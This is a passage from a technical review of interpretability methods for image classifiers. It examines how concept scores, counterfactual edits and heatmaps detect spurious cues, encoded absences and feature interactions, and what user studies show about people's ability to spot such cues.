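| Penalty on both maps | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

Adding a chart to malignant images cuts the second classifier's accuracy from 0.88 to 0.17. An investigator who tested it only on images without charts would probably conclude that the repair had worked, because its average accuracy on those images is 0.77, close to the 0.81 of a classifier trained without the planted cue. With both penalties, accuracy on images without charts reaches 0.81, which Hesse and colleagues take as evidence that they removed the bias. That seems too generous, since adding a chart still lowers accuracy on malignant images by 45 percentage points.

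The advantage of the second penalty also varied. When the team planted the bias in only half of the training samples, average accuracy with the link reversed was 0.46 with one map penalized and 0.64 with both. For a vision transformer, the figures were 0.56 and 0.60. In the main experiment, the team chose the strength of each penalty by testing on unbiased data. They also needed the outline of every chart, so the method can repair reliance only on an absence that is already known.

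### A concept score near zero

TCAV should also detect an encoded absence, although this is a derivation that Hesse and colleagues did not test. If a concept suppresses a class, a small step towards the concept should lower the class score on nearly every image of that class. The TCAV score is the share of these images on which the class score rises, so it should be close to 0. In the green-pixel example, a step that increases only the green unit lowers the "no green" score at a rate of 2 on every picture, so the TCAV score for "green" is exactly 0.

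A reader who scans a table for high scores will miss a low one, and low scores can also be mislabelled. The significance test of Kim and colleagues works in both directions, so a score near 0 can pass it. But in their audit of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, they describe a concept with a low score for the most severe grade as irrelevant. If the score was well below 0.5, the classifier was more likely counting that concept against the grade. Wenkmann and Garreau read low scores as a strong negative effect and scores near 0.5 as no consistent effect. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports the distance from 0.5, which makes a score of 0 as easy to notice as a score of 1 but hides the direction. Reporting both distance and direction is safest.

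A score of 0 is still ambiguous because, as Schnoor and colleagues point out, zero sensitivities count the same as negative ones. Absent concepts could easily produce zero sensitivities. Suppose the investigator chooses the layer just before negative values are set to zero, and the green unit is at −1 on every picture without green. An infinitesimal step towards green leaves the unit below zero, so nothing later in the network changes, and both the sensitivity and the TCAV score are 0. They would also be 0 if the network ignored green altogether. The average sensitivity would distinguish strong suppression from no local response, but she has to insert the whole concept to distinguish a suppressor that a tiny step fails to trigger from a concept with no effect.

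### Inserting what is missing

Editing images to add a concept measures the reliance directly. The average change in the class score is called the causal concept effect, and it is negative when the classifier treats the concept's absence as evidence for the class. It also matters whether the edit adds or removes the concept, as the real charts in the ISIC archive show.

Nauta and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the archive. When they removed charts from benign test images and filled the gaps with generated skin, the share correctly classified as benign fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. When they inserted charts into malignant test images, the share correctly classified as malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Removing charts alone would have missed this more dangerous error, in which the classifier labels malignant lesions benign. The team suspects that charts tend to appear beside clearly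 benign lesions, which would leave the classifier with enough other evidence after the charts are removed.

They also checked that the inserted charts were not covering something important. They discarded images in which a chart overlapped the lesion, and they filled the same areas with generated skin instead of a chart, which did not produce similar falls.

However, inserting an object can affect a classifier that never learned to use it. Nauta and colleagues painted over all the charts in the training images and trained a new classifier, which therefore could not have learned to rely on them. Inserting charts still reduced the share of malignant images it classified correctly from 83.9% to 51.2%. One possible reason they give is that the charts were unlike anything in its training data. A fall after insertion is therefore not entirely due to a learned shortcut, and the investigator needs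 to compare it with the fall in a classifier trained without the cue.

This affects the planted experiment too. The fall from 0.88 to 0.43 that remained after both penalties may have occurred partly because the classifier was reacting to an unfamiliar object. Hesse and colleagues report the clean classifier's accuracy only on images without charts, so we can't tell from their results how much of the fall this explains.

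The measured effect also depends on how the chart is inserted. Adding it as in training lowered the malignant logit from −0.06 to −0.73, while pasting in a patch cut from another image lowered it to −0.98. Both methods show suppression, but pasting made it look about a third larger.

### Present for one class or absent for another

A counterfactual search might automatically add the chart to a malignant image, since that small change flips the decision. Hesse and colleagues argue that the result would still not explain an encoded absence. They tested the green-pixel network with the method from *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), which swaps regions between two images until the prediction changes. The method correctly identified the green pixel, but it could not show whether the network used green as evidence for "green", against "no green", or both.

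Part of the difficulty is that a swap removes one feature whenever it adds another. Replacing an Irish setter's snout with a spaniel's removes evidence for the setter and adds a feature that may count against it. It would help to hide the setter's snout in one edit and paste a spaniel's snout into a corner of the picture in another.

An older method avoids deletions altogether. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrowed the idea of a pertinent negative from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no chills or sputum probably has flu rather than pneumonia, so the missing symptoms are part of the explanation. For an image x of class t, their method looks for a small addition δ that changes the class, by minimising

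c · max( score of t − highest other score, −κ ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

with both scores computed on x + δ. The first term rewards a change of class, up to a margin κ, and the other two keep the addition small. An optional further term keeps the image realistic. For a handwritten 3, the method found a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5. The 3 is a 3 partly because that line is absent.

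The only pictures of visible objects in their experiments were white digits on black, where a black pixel means that nothing is there. For colour images, they suggested using the most common pixel value as the equivalent of black. In a follow-up from the same group, *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain why this kind of addition fails. If an object is darker than its background, "adding" brightness to its pixels makes it disappear. They redefine an addition as a change that raises the scores of some attributes, such as glasses or a smile, without lowering any others. That works for colour photographs, but the attributes again have to come from a list or from factors that a generator has learned. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative amounts to finding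 a counterfactual.

Even when nothing is deleted, it can be unclear whether the line turns a 3 into a 5 by raising the score for 5 or by lowering the score for 3. Similarly, a chart could add 3 to the benign logit in one network and subtract 3 from the malignant logit in an otherwise identical network. Whether this difference matters depends on what the investigator wants to know.

| | Benign | Malignant | Scar | Prediction |
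|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either network, no chart | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Malignant |
| Chart raises "benign" | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | Benign |
| Chart lowers "malignant" | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | Scar |

Without the "scar" class, the two networks would give the same probabilities, and therefore make the same decision, on every image, because a network normally computes probabilities from the differences between logits. Setpal and Liu (2026) point out in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* that adding the same amount to every logit can change the heatmap of each class without changing any prediction. If there are only two classes and the investigator just wants to know whether the chart affects the diagnosis, she can ignore the distinction.

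With a third class, the distinction affects which mistake the classifier makes. It also matters for repairs. In the planted chart example, a penalty on the benign map fixes only the network in which the chart raises "benign". Setpal and Liu subtract one class's map from another's, which gives the chart the same value in both networks. For two classes, a penalty on this difference should therefore work against both kinds of reliance.

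Recording every logit before and after an insertion shows which ones changed. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) makes a similar distinction for concepts that software has extracted from a network's activations. It divides a concept's effect on the difference between two logits into support for one class and suppression of the other. For beagles and English foxhounds, which the network often confused, several important concepts raised both logits, so their effects on the difference partly cancelled out. For beagles and Rhodesian ridgebacks, which it confused less, some concepts raised the "beagle" logit while barely affecting or slightly lowering the "ridgeback" logit.

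Like an ordinary heatmap, however, their method cannot show the effect of a feature that is absent from the image. It multiplies each concept's effect by the amount of the concept in the image, so a ridgeback feature that a beagle photograph lacks gets a score of 0. To find out whether that feature counts against "beagle", the investigator would have to extract concepts from photographs of ridgebacks and score them on those photographs.

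## Testing for cues that count only in combination

Suppose a classifier for knee arthritis learns from X-rays taken at two hospitals. The first hospital stamps a tag on X-rays that show arthritis, and the second stamps one on X-rays that don't. The second hospital's scanner also produces darker images. A tag is then evidence for arthritis on a bright X-ray and evidence against it on a dark one. A classifier that exploits this perfectly outputs 1 ("arthritis") when an X-ray has exactly one of the two features, tag and darkness:

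| | Bright | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | f(0, 0) = 0 | f(0, 1) = 1 |
| Tag | f(1, 0) = 1 | f(1, 1) = 0 |

Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or, or XOR. Knowing only whether an X-ray has a tag, or only whether it is dark, doesn't help to predict the output, but the two facts together determine the output.

### Effects that cancel out

The values in this part are derivations from the definitions, not experimental results. They assume that all four kinds of X-ray are equally common.

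Adding a tag raises the output by 1 on bright X-rays and lowers it by 1 on dark ones, so its average causal effect is

½ [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] + ½ [f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)] = ½ (1) + ½ (−1) = 0

The same calculation gives 0 for darkness. An investigator looking only at average effects would conclude that the classifier ignores both features, although changing either one flips every prediction. The effects cancel exactly only in a balanced test set. If a share p of the X-rays is dark, the tag's average effect is 1 − 2p, which is 0.4 when 30% are dark and −0.4 when 70% are. Two investigators testing the same classifier on different test sets could therefore disagree about whether the tag counts for or against arthritis.

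The TCAV score has a similar problem. Suppose a layer has one unit for the tag (a) and one for darkness (b), and the rest of the network computes the arthritis score as a + b − 2ab, which matches the table in all four cells. The slope with respect to the tag is 1 − 2b, or +1 on bright X-rays and −1 on dark ones. The arthritis class contains equal numbers of tagged bright and untagged dark X-rays, so the TCAV score for the tag is 0.5. Random vectors also score 0.5 on average, so the tag would fail the usual significance test. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) warns that the TCAV score assumes a first-order relationship between concept and output, so it might miss the concepts in an exclusive-or.

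A later layer may have one unit for "tag but not dark" and another for "dark but not tag", with the class score as their sum. The investigator could then use X-rays with exactly one of the features as her concept images. Activations average (0.5, 0.5) for these images and (0, 0) for the other X-rays, and the concept gets a TCAV score of 1. The same test fails in the earlier layer, because both sets average (0.5, 0.5) and no flat boundary separates them. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) does not require a flat boundary. It lets a concept occupy a region of the layer's space, which could include both clusters. With either method, she has to suspect the combination before she can collect the images.

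Some measures based on changing one feature at a time do detect the tag. The flip rate is 100%, and the average absolute change in the output, which Luo and colleagues use, is 1. The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues is 1 for both classes, because adding the tag moves every bright X-ray from "healthy" to "arthritis" and every dark one from "arthritis" to "healthy". An ordinary shortcut moves images into only one class.

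The practical rule is to report both how often predictions flip and the average direction of the change. If many predictions flip but the changes average out to about zero, the cue's effect may depend on another feature, or the edit may be disturbing images at random. To tell these apart, the investigator can sort the images by whether the edit raised or lowered the score and compare the two groups. In this example, one group would be all bright and the other all dark, which she might notice even if she had never listed darkness as a possible cue.

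### Editing two features at once

To measure how strongly two features interact, she needs four versions of each image: the original, one with each feature changed, and one with both changed. The interaction contrast is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2

This is the tag's effect on dark X-rays minus its effect on bright ones. It is 0 if the features don't interact, and for outputs between 0 and 1 it lies between −2 and 2. Changing both features together without also changing each one separately would be misleading, because in this example the combined change doesn't flip any predictions.

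The contrast also separates patterns that look identical when she edits only the tag:

| The classifier outputs 1 for | Average effect of the tag | Predictions flipped by changing the tag | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any X-ray with a tag | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Exactly one feature | 0 | 100% | −2 |
| Both features together | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| At least one feature | 0.5 | 50% | −1 |

The last two rows need different repairs. If the classifier needs both features, removing the tags from incoming X-rays stops it from using the shortcut. If either feature alone is enough, darkness will still trigger the shortcut after the tags are removed.

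The contrast depends on whether it is calculated from logits or probabilities. Suppose the logit for arthritis is −4 with neither feature, and each feature adds 2. The contrast in logits is 0 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the network adds the two cues. The corresponding probabilities are 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, and their contrast is 0.28. Logits are better for showing how the network combines evidence, but the investigator should also record whether the joint edit changes the decision, since cues that only add up can change it too.

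### The cost of testing pairs

With n concepts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Counting the original and the single edits, which all the pairs share, the number of versions of each image grows quickly:

| Concepts | Pairs | Versions of each image | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 56 | 120 |
| 30 | 435 | 466 | 4,060 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 5,051 | 161,700 |

Testing every pair of 100 concepts on 1,000 photographs would require about 5 million images. DiDAE, the fast method that edits along dictionary directions, produces about 14 images per second for faces and 0.35 for tissue samples on one graphics processor, according to Bender and colleagues. At those rates, generating the images would take four days for faces and more than five months for tissue. Even if no concepts interacted, testing each pair at the 5% level would also produce about 250 false alarms among the 4,950 pairs.

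One way to run fewer tests is to edit each concept alone first, then pair only the concepts whose edits flip more predictions than edits known to be irrelevant. The features of an exclusive-or pass this screen easily, whereas a screen based on average effects would discard them. But the test images need to include every combination of features. If nearly all of them have both a tag and a dark background, and either one is enough for the classifier, removing just one will rarely flip its prediction.

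### Ambiguous images and relations between parts

Weaker interactions are probably more common than an exact exclusive-or. A classifier might use a cue only when its main evidence is unclear. If changing such a cue flips half the predictions for the 10% of images that are ambiguous, and none elsewhere, the overall flip rate is 5%, not far above the rates of up to 3.6% for the irrelevant parameters in Two4Two, the dataset of rendered animals. Reporting flip rates separately for images near the decision boundary would make the cue much easier to detect.

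However, flips confined to ambiguous images don't prove an interaction. A cue that shifts the logit by the same small amount on every image will also flip only the close cases. The animals' colour in Two4Two seems to be such a cue. Sixt and colleagues made it informative mainly where the leg position leaves the class in doubt, so an ideal classifier would ignore it elsewhere. If colour had moved the logit for only a tenth of the animals, a straight line fitted to all of them would have had an R² of about 0.1, but the measured value was 0.751. The median change in the logit was also larger for colour than for the irrelevant parameters, which would be unlikely if most animals had been unaffected. The network apparently learned a simpler rule than the ideal one and used colour for most animals.

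The two animals differ in the position of their legs relative to the spine. Legs at column 40 of the picture extend past a spine that ends at column 30, but not past one that ends at column 50. Moving only the legs or only the spine can flip the prediction, while moving both by the same amount should change nothing. Sixt and colleagues point out that methods analysing patches separately cannot explain such a relation between parts.

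The Two4Two program has a setting for the position of the legs relative to the spine, so changing that one setting is enough to show that the relation matters. An investigator who listed "legs" and "spine" as separate concepts would have to edit both together to find out that only their relative position matters. Whether cues have to be tested in combination therefore depends partly on how the investigator describes the image, just as "exactly one feature" can serve as a single concept in the right layer.

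### What existing tools do with combinations

StylEx, which trains an image generator for each classifier, can change several attributes of one image together. It first changes the attribute with the largest effect, then the one with the largest effect after that change, and so on until the decision flips. *Explaining in Style* shows a diseased leaf for which three edits each had a small effect but together changed the prediction to "healthy". For a classifier of cats and dogs, up to ten edits flipped only 25% of the decisions, and it took 40 edits to flip 94%. These results show that evidence accumulates, but not that the attributes interact, because three independent cues would behave the same way.

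StylEx would probably miss an exclusive-or. When it searches for attributes that raise a class score, it discards any attribute for which the average score rises in both directions. Strengthening the tag raises the arthritis score on bright X-rays without a tag, and weakening it raises the score on dark X-rays with one. If strengthening a tag that is already fully present, or weakening one that is already absent, has little effect, both averages are positive and StylEx drops the tag. Its step-by-step search also has trouble with a classifier that needs both features. Starting from an X-ray with neither, adding one doesn't change the score, so the search has no basis for selecting it.

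A pair edit in DiDAE lowers one coefficient to its smallest value and raises another to its largest in a single step. Bender and colleagues introduced pair edits because changing one coefficient often can't move an image across the decision boundary. For a classifier of crocodiles and lizards, the five highest-ranked directions were all pairs, some of which swapped one background for another. But DiDAE treats each pair as one direction and doesn't compare it with the two separate edits, so the contrast remains unknown. In the X-ray example, a pair edit that removes the tag and darkens the image moves it from one arthritis cell of the table to the other, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

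DiDAE also selects its candidates with a linear approximation of the classifier. In the balanced example, neither feature correlates with the output, so both get a weight of zero and DiDAE edits neither unless the dictionary contains a direction for their combination.

ICON, which divides a layer's variance among listed concepts, is also linear. Variance from nonlinear encoding counts as unexplained, so a large unexplained share could be a sign of an interaction. But *ICON decomposition* also includes the true label in the list. If the audit images come from the same two hospitals, "exactly one feature" coincides with the label, so ICON attributes the variance to the label and the classifier looks sound. The investigator could add a column for every pair of concepts, but 30 concepts would require 435 more columns, and the paper's simulations went up to 100 concepts.

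The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues is better suited to combinations, because it uses a small nonlinear network to predict the class from a set of concepts:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the classifier − accuracy of guessing)

In the X-ray example, the tag alone gives 50% accuracy and a completeness of 0, as does darkness alone, while the two together give a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues extend this to an exclusive-or of any number of concepts, where leaving out any one reduces completeness to 0. An investigator who adds concepts one at a time would therefore see completeness stay at 0 until she adds the last one.

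They then divide the completeness among the concepts with Shapley values, which average a concept's contribution over all the orders in which the concepts could join the set. The tag contributes 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so it gets 0.5, and so does darkness. These values show that both concepts matter, but two independent cues that each supplied half the completeness would get the same values. Detecting that the tag and darkness work together requires looking at the completeness of each subset.

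*Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) criticises earlier concept methods for treating concepts as independent. It scores each concept together with only its neighbours in the image, which keeps the calculation manageable. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (2021) measures whether the presence of one pixel changes the importance of another. A 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and a global cue such as darkness would be spread over many of them.

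### Benchmarks with planted combinations

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built an exclusive-or rule into 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image contains a T-shaped and an L-shaped figure on a noisy background, and each figure is either lighter or darker than its surroundings. One class contains the images in which both figures are lighter or both are darker, and the other contains the rest. All four combinations are equally common, so the brightness of one figure alone gives no information about the class. The two types of neural network they trained reached 99.9% to 100% accuracy, so the networks almost certainly learned the combination.

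They tested 16 heatmap methods by how much importance each gave to the pixels of the two figures. On smooth, cloudy backgrounds, a simple edge detector that doesn't use the classifier at all beat nearly all of them. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduced PatternLocal, a heatmap method that did clearly better on the exclusive-or images than the alternatives, which were again heatmaps and edge detectors. But a perfect score on this benchmark means only that the map highlights both figures, which would also be the correct map for a classifier that added up evidence from the two figures separately.

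PatternLocal also aims to remove features that help the classifier but are not related to the class. Clark, Wilming and Haufe give the example of background pixels that show how bright the lighting is, which a network can use to correct the brightness of an object. Removing these features makes sense for learning about the class, but it is a drawback when testing what the classifier relies on, because the classifier does use the background, and a change in lighting there could alter its prediction.

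Other datasets define classes by logical rules. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, describes one with 6,000 images of small shapes available for training concepts. In its example rule, an image belongs to the class if it contains a hexagon and a star, or an ellipse and a star, or a triangle, an ellipse and a star. The last condition is redundant, so the rule requires a star plus either a hexagon or an ellipse. The triangle should have no effect and could serve as a control.

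*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program that draws rows of handwritten zeros and ones and labels each row by any logical formula the user supplies, including exclusive-or. Another of its tasks uses a relation between objects, labelling a scene positive if at least two objects share both shape and colour. The paper uses TCAV to read concepts out of ordinary networks, but its aim is to check whether a network has learned the intended concepts. With exclusive-or, a network that mistakes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 still gets all the labels right.

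Yeh and colleagues likewise used images with up to 15 shapes to test whether their method finds the right concepts. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) uses a version whose classes are combinations of five shapes, and measures how well each discovered concept covers its shape. A method could find all five shapes without showing how the classifier combines them.

No published study appears to have planted an interaction in images and then tested whether concept scores, attribute edits or generated counterfactuals reveal it. The XAI-TRIS images would make such a test easy, because a program can draw all four versions of each one. If the derivations above are right, changing the brightness of either figure should flip nearly every prediction, but the figure's TCAV score in an early layer should be close to 0.5.

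## What people conclude from the explanations

A counterfactual image can change exactly the right feature and flip the classifier's decision, but an investigator learns nothing from it without noticing how it differs from the original and putting the difference into words. Flip rates and repair gains don't measure whether people can do this, so researchers show people explanations and compare their conclusions with what the classifier relies on.

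### A plain grid against counterfactuals and concepts

Sixt and colleagues ran such a study on Two4Two, the rendered animals whose colour and block shape they had linked to the class. They recruited 240 people with academic degrees and registered their hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting data. Participants watched three tutorial videos, then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Leg position, colour and block shape were relevant, while background and posture were not. Guessing would get 50% of the answers right.

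Each participant saw one of three displays:

- **Image grid.** This baseline uses only the classifier's output. Fifty pictures stand in five columns, ordered by logit from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
- **Counterfactuals.** Each row shows one animal changing step by step as its score moves between the classes. The classifier is an invertible network, so software can turn altered activations back into a picture. If the logit is w · z + b, moving the activations from z to z + αw changes it by α(w · w), so the step size α sets the change in score exactly.
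- **Concepts.** An algorithm splits one layer's activations into ten directions, and the team kept the five that correlated best with the logit. Each appears as a set of example pictures with the matching regions highlighted.

The team left out 48 people whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstanding, and analysed the other 192. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
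|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

(The paper's text gives 31.7% for concepts overall.) Counterfactuals and the grid did not differ significantly overall. Counterfactuals helped people identify the legs and the colour as cues, but also made them more likely to blame the background. The comparisons for single attributes were not preregistered, although the team corrected them for multiple testing.

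The counterfactuals changed the background very slightly, which misled a fifth of the participants. In their written answers, 21 participants mentioned noticing the change. Of these, 12 concluded that the background was relevant and 9 that the change was too small to matter. Those 12 account for nearly all of the 13 wrong answers about the background. The team also trained a separate network to read attributes off a picture, and it measured an average change along a row of 0.045 for the background and 0.440 for the animal's colour.

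The gain on colour from using counterfactuals instead of the grid looks smaller once false alarms are counted. With counterfactuals, 82% of people correctly called colour relevant and 21% wrongly called the background relevant, a difference of 61 points. With the grid, the figures were 59% and 4%, a difference of 55 points. Some of the gain may therefore come from people being more willing to call anything that changes relevant.

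The exclusions also complicate the comparison, because an investigator choosing a display for her colleagues should care about the people who misunderstand it. The team removed 9 of the 80 people who saw the grid, 18 of the 80 who saw counterfactuals and 21 of the 80 who saw concepts. If everyone removed had scored 50%, the average over all 80 would have been about 77% in both the grid and counterfactual groups.

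### What the grid can and cannot show

The grid did well partly because readers could see the planted cues as trends. If the pictures on the left are mostly cubic and those on the right mostly round, a reader will notice. Readers can also see global cues, such as brightness, this way without a highlighted region.

But the grid shows only which attributes correlate with the score. In Two4Two, block shape correlates with leg position, so a classifier that used the legs and ignored shape would produce much the same trend, and readers would presumably still wrongly call shape relevant. The 93.0% for shape is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Comparing the scores of photographs that happen to have a concept with those that don't has the same weakness. A grid in which the suspected cue varies independently of the other features would avoid the problem, but building one requires already suspecting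 a particular cue.

Results with the grid also vary from one group to another. In a preliminary study by the same team, 74.4% of the 43 people who used it judged shape correctly, compared with 93.0% in the main study. For colour, the figures were 48.8% and 59.2%. In an earlier test by Schuessler and colleagues with 30 people, 43% found the colour bias and 47% found the rotation bias. So a better method could do much better than the grid, at least for subtle cues.

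Many participants who missed the colour bias expected every picture to fit the rule. One reasoned that colour could not matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. Others understood that blue might make Peeky more likely without guaranteeing it, which helped them cope with exceptions. A sentence in the instructions explaining this might prevent some of these errors, whichever display people use.

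### Why the concepts did so badly

People who learned nothing from the concepts should have scored about 50%, so a score of 32% means the display misled them. On average, 37% recognized a relevant attribute as relevant, and 75% mistook an irrelevant one for relevant.

Sixt and colleagues had predicted poor results because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. One participant wrote that highlighting on the animal could be due to colour, shape or rotation. Another expected only the legs and adjacent spine to be highlighted if leg position mattered, but saw the whole animal highlighted. These comments explain why people missed relevant attributes better than they explain why so many thought the background mattered.

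The result is as much evidence about highlighted regions as about concepts. The directions also correlated only weakly with the output (0.21 to 0.34), so even a perfect display might not have revealed much. Editing an animal along each direction, or attaching a score to a named concept such as "blue", would be a different test.

A clearer display also cannot help if the algorithm never isolates the cue. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of one popular discovery method on their planted cues, it isolated the hospital tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

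### Rating a dog classifier for deployment

In a user study, Adebayo and colleagues showed 200 people the output of dog-breed classifiers and asked how likely they were to recommend each one for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious cues.

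Participants saw predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: heatmaps, TCAV scores, or the training images that most influenced each prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not told: clean classifier | Not told: reliant classifier | Told: clean classifier | Told: reliant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
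| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been told about the cues and saw TCAV scores gave the classifier that relied on them a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works when the reader doesn't know what to look for.

The median ratings are slightly more encouraging. People who weren't told gave the reliant classifier a 3 and the clean one a 4, whether they saw heatmaps or TCAV scores. The paper marks both lower ratings as statistically significant. Perhaps these people suspected a problem, but not strongly enough to reject the classifier. An engineer with similar doubts may investigate further.

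The one clear rejection is weak evidence, though, because it rests on a gap of one point between the reliant classifier and the clean one. People who were told about the cues but saw no explanation rated the reliant classifier a point higher than the clean one, which makes no sense as a response to the cue. The rejection would be more convincing if the same group had given the clean classifier a 4, because a warning about spurious cues may make people suspicious of any classifier.

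### Locating a cue and naming it

Readers of a heatmap must work out for themselves what matters within the highlighted area. In the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, online workers used heatmaps to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more, and did little better than chance. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The two heatmap methods never both conveyed the right answer in the same case.

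TCAV scores did better in that experiment, but the workers never saw them, so the experiment compared people's reading of heatmaps with numbers that nobody had to interpret. The team did consult a doctor about the diabetic eye disease classifier. TCAV gave aneurysms a fairly high score for the mild grade, although they indicate a more severe one, and the doctor said she would like to tell the model to put less weight on them. This is encouraging, but it comes from one expert and involves a concept the team had already chosen to test.

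Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, tested whether heatmaps help people detect a bias involving both skin tone and pose. They trained biased face-recognition models on data in which either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front, and a fair model on balanced data. Forty people compared heatmaps from a fair and a biased model. With one biased model, they chose the fair one 52.8% of the time, which is close to guessing. With the other, they chose the biased one 58.1% of the time. The reported p-value of 0.005 seems to treat every trial as independent, although each person completed 32, so the preference for the biased model is less certain than it looks. Either way, the heatmaps didn't help people identify the fair model. No region of a face corresponds to the combination of skin tone and pose that was missing from the biased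 models' training data.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether better heatmaps could solve the problem. Their 200 participants saw curves instead of images. A simulated AI sorted the curves by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. The heatmap marked the stretch, and participants had to work out what about it mattered. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, they predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves.

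| Overlap between heatmap and true stretch | Correct predictions | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did little better than guessing once the heatmaps' overlap fell to 70%. Even with perfectly placed heatmaps, 31 of 51 people named a wrong rule, such as the overall trend of the curve, and another 6 named none. Some people who predicted well also described the wrong pattern. The designers made the curves hard to read without help, and photographs may be easier. Still, the curves isolate the difficulty that colour and brightness pose in images.

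### Seeing a cue without objecting to it

A reader may see that a classifier uses the background and not consider it a problem. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict on whether the situation was dangerous. They explained each verdict with five more images that the AI treated as similar to the photograph. All five matched the photograph on the features the AI used but varied in the features it didn't use.

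Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100. They gave higher ratings when the person's distance from the tracks was the same in all five images (60.1) than when it varied (48.5), and likewise for direction and action. An AI that also keeps the background the same is relying on something irrelevant, so it should get a lower rating. But it got 55.0, against 53.6 when the background varied, and the difference was not significant. For 40 of the 59 people, the background changed the average rating by less than 5 points. Of the rest, 14 rated the AI at least 5 points higher when the background was repeated, and five rated it at least 5 points higher when the background varied.

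An instruction video had warned participants that explanations can be too similar to the original image and that this casts doubt on the AI's robustness. The background was also repeated exactly, which is far easier to spot than a shared property such as sunny weather. Worse, when the images varied in distance, the most important feature, people preferred those with the repeated background, even though the background was the wrong feature for the AI to keep.

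This may be because people like explanations that match closely. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) used a similar set-up, and Müller and Klausing report that its participants rated sensible generalisations as low as systematic mistakes. Alternatively, people may check only whether the pictures show the things that make a situation dangerous. We can't tell from the ratings whether people failed to notice the background or didn't mind it.

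Deployment ratings are ambiguous in the same way. In pilot studies for Two4Two, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. So some of the participants who gave the reliant dog classifier a 3 or 4 may have noticed the cue and accepted it.

### Practitioners who can test their guesses

The participants in most of these studies could only look. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, let eight machine-learning researchers and engineers intervene in CLIP, the network that matches images with descriptions. A sparse autoencoder had split its representation into components, and the screen ranked these by their contribution to the prediction. A slider m, from −1 to 1, changed a component's activation a to

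a′ = a(1 + m)

so that −1 removed the component and 1 doubled it.

The eight participants investigated two known flaws: text written over a picture determined the label, and replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one. Seven recognised the first flaw and all eight recognised the second. With the sliders, everyone corrected every prediction, and most said afterwards that they trusted the explanations because they had seen the model respond.

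Labarta and colleagues stress that both flaws were easy to guess from the pictures. The screen also showed the true label. One participant asked for a case they could not have worked out on their own. Nobody has yet run the same test with blur or stain.

In three of the 16 corrections, the participant had not identified the responsible component. One person fixed the text problem on the fourth attempt without recognising it. A corrected prediction is therefore poor evidence that the person understood the flaw. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) suggests that the opportunity to intervene can also confuse people when the model is inaccurate, as its users may not have understood how their changes to concepts related to its predictions.

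Practitioners, too, risk reading explanations to fit a theory they already hold. Balayn et al. (2022) found that many kinds of explanation helped users identify bugs in vision models, but that confirmation bias sometimes led them to the wrong bug. A slider offers some protection, provided users also try it on components they don't suspect. In the study by Labarta and colleagues, seven of the eight participants mostly suppressed suspicious components, and only two tried strengthening the ones that supported the right answer.

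### What the question measures

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they asked.

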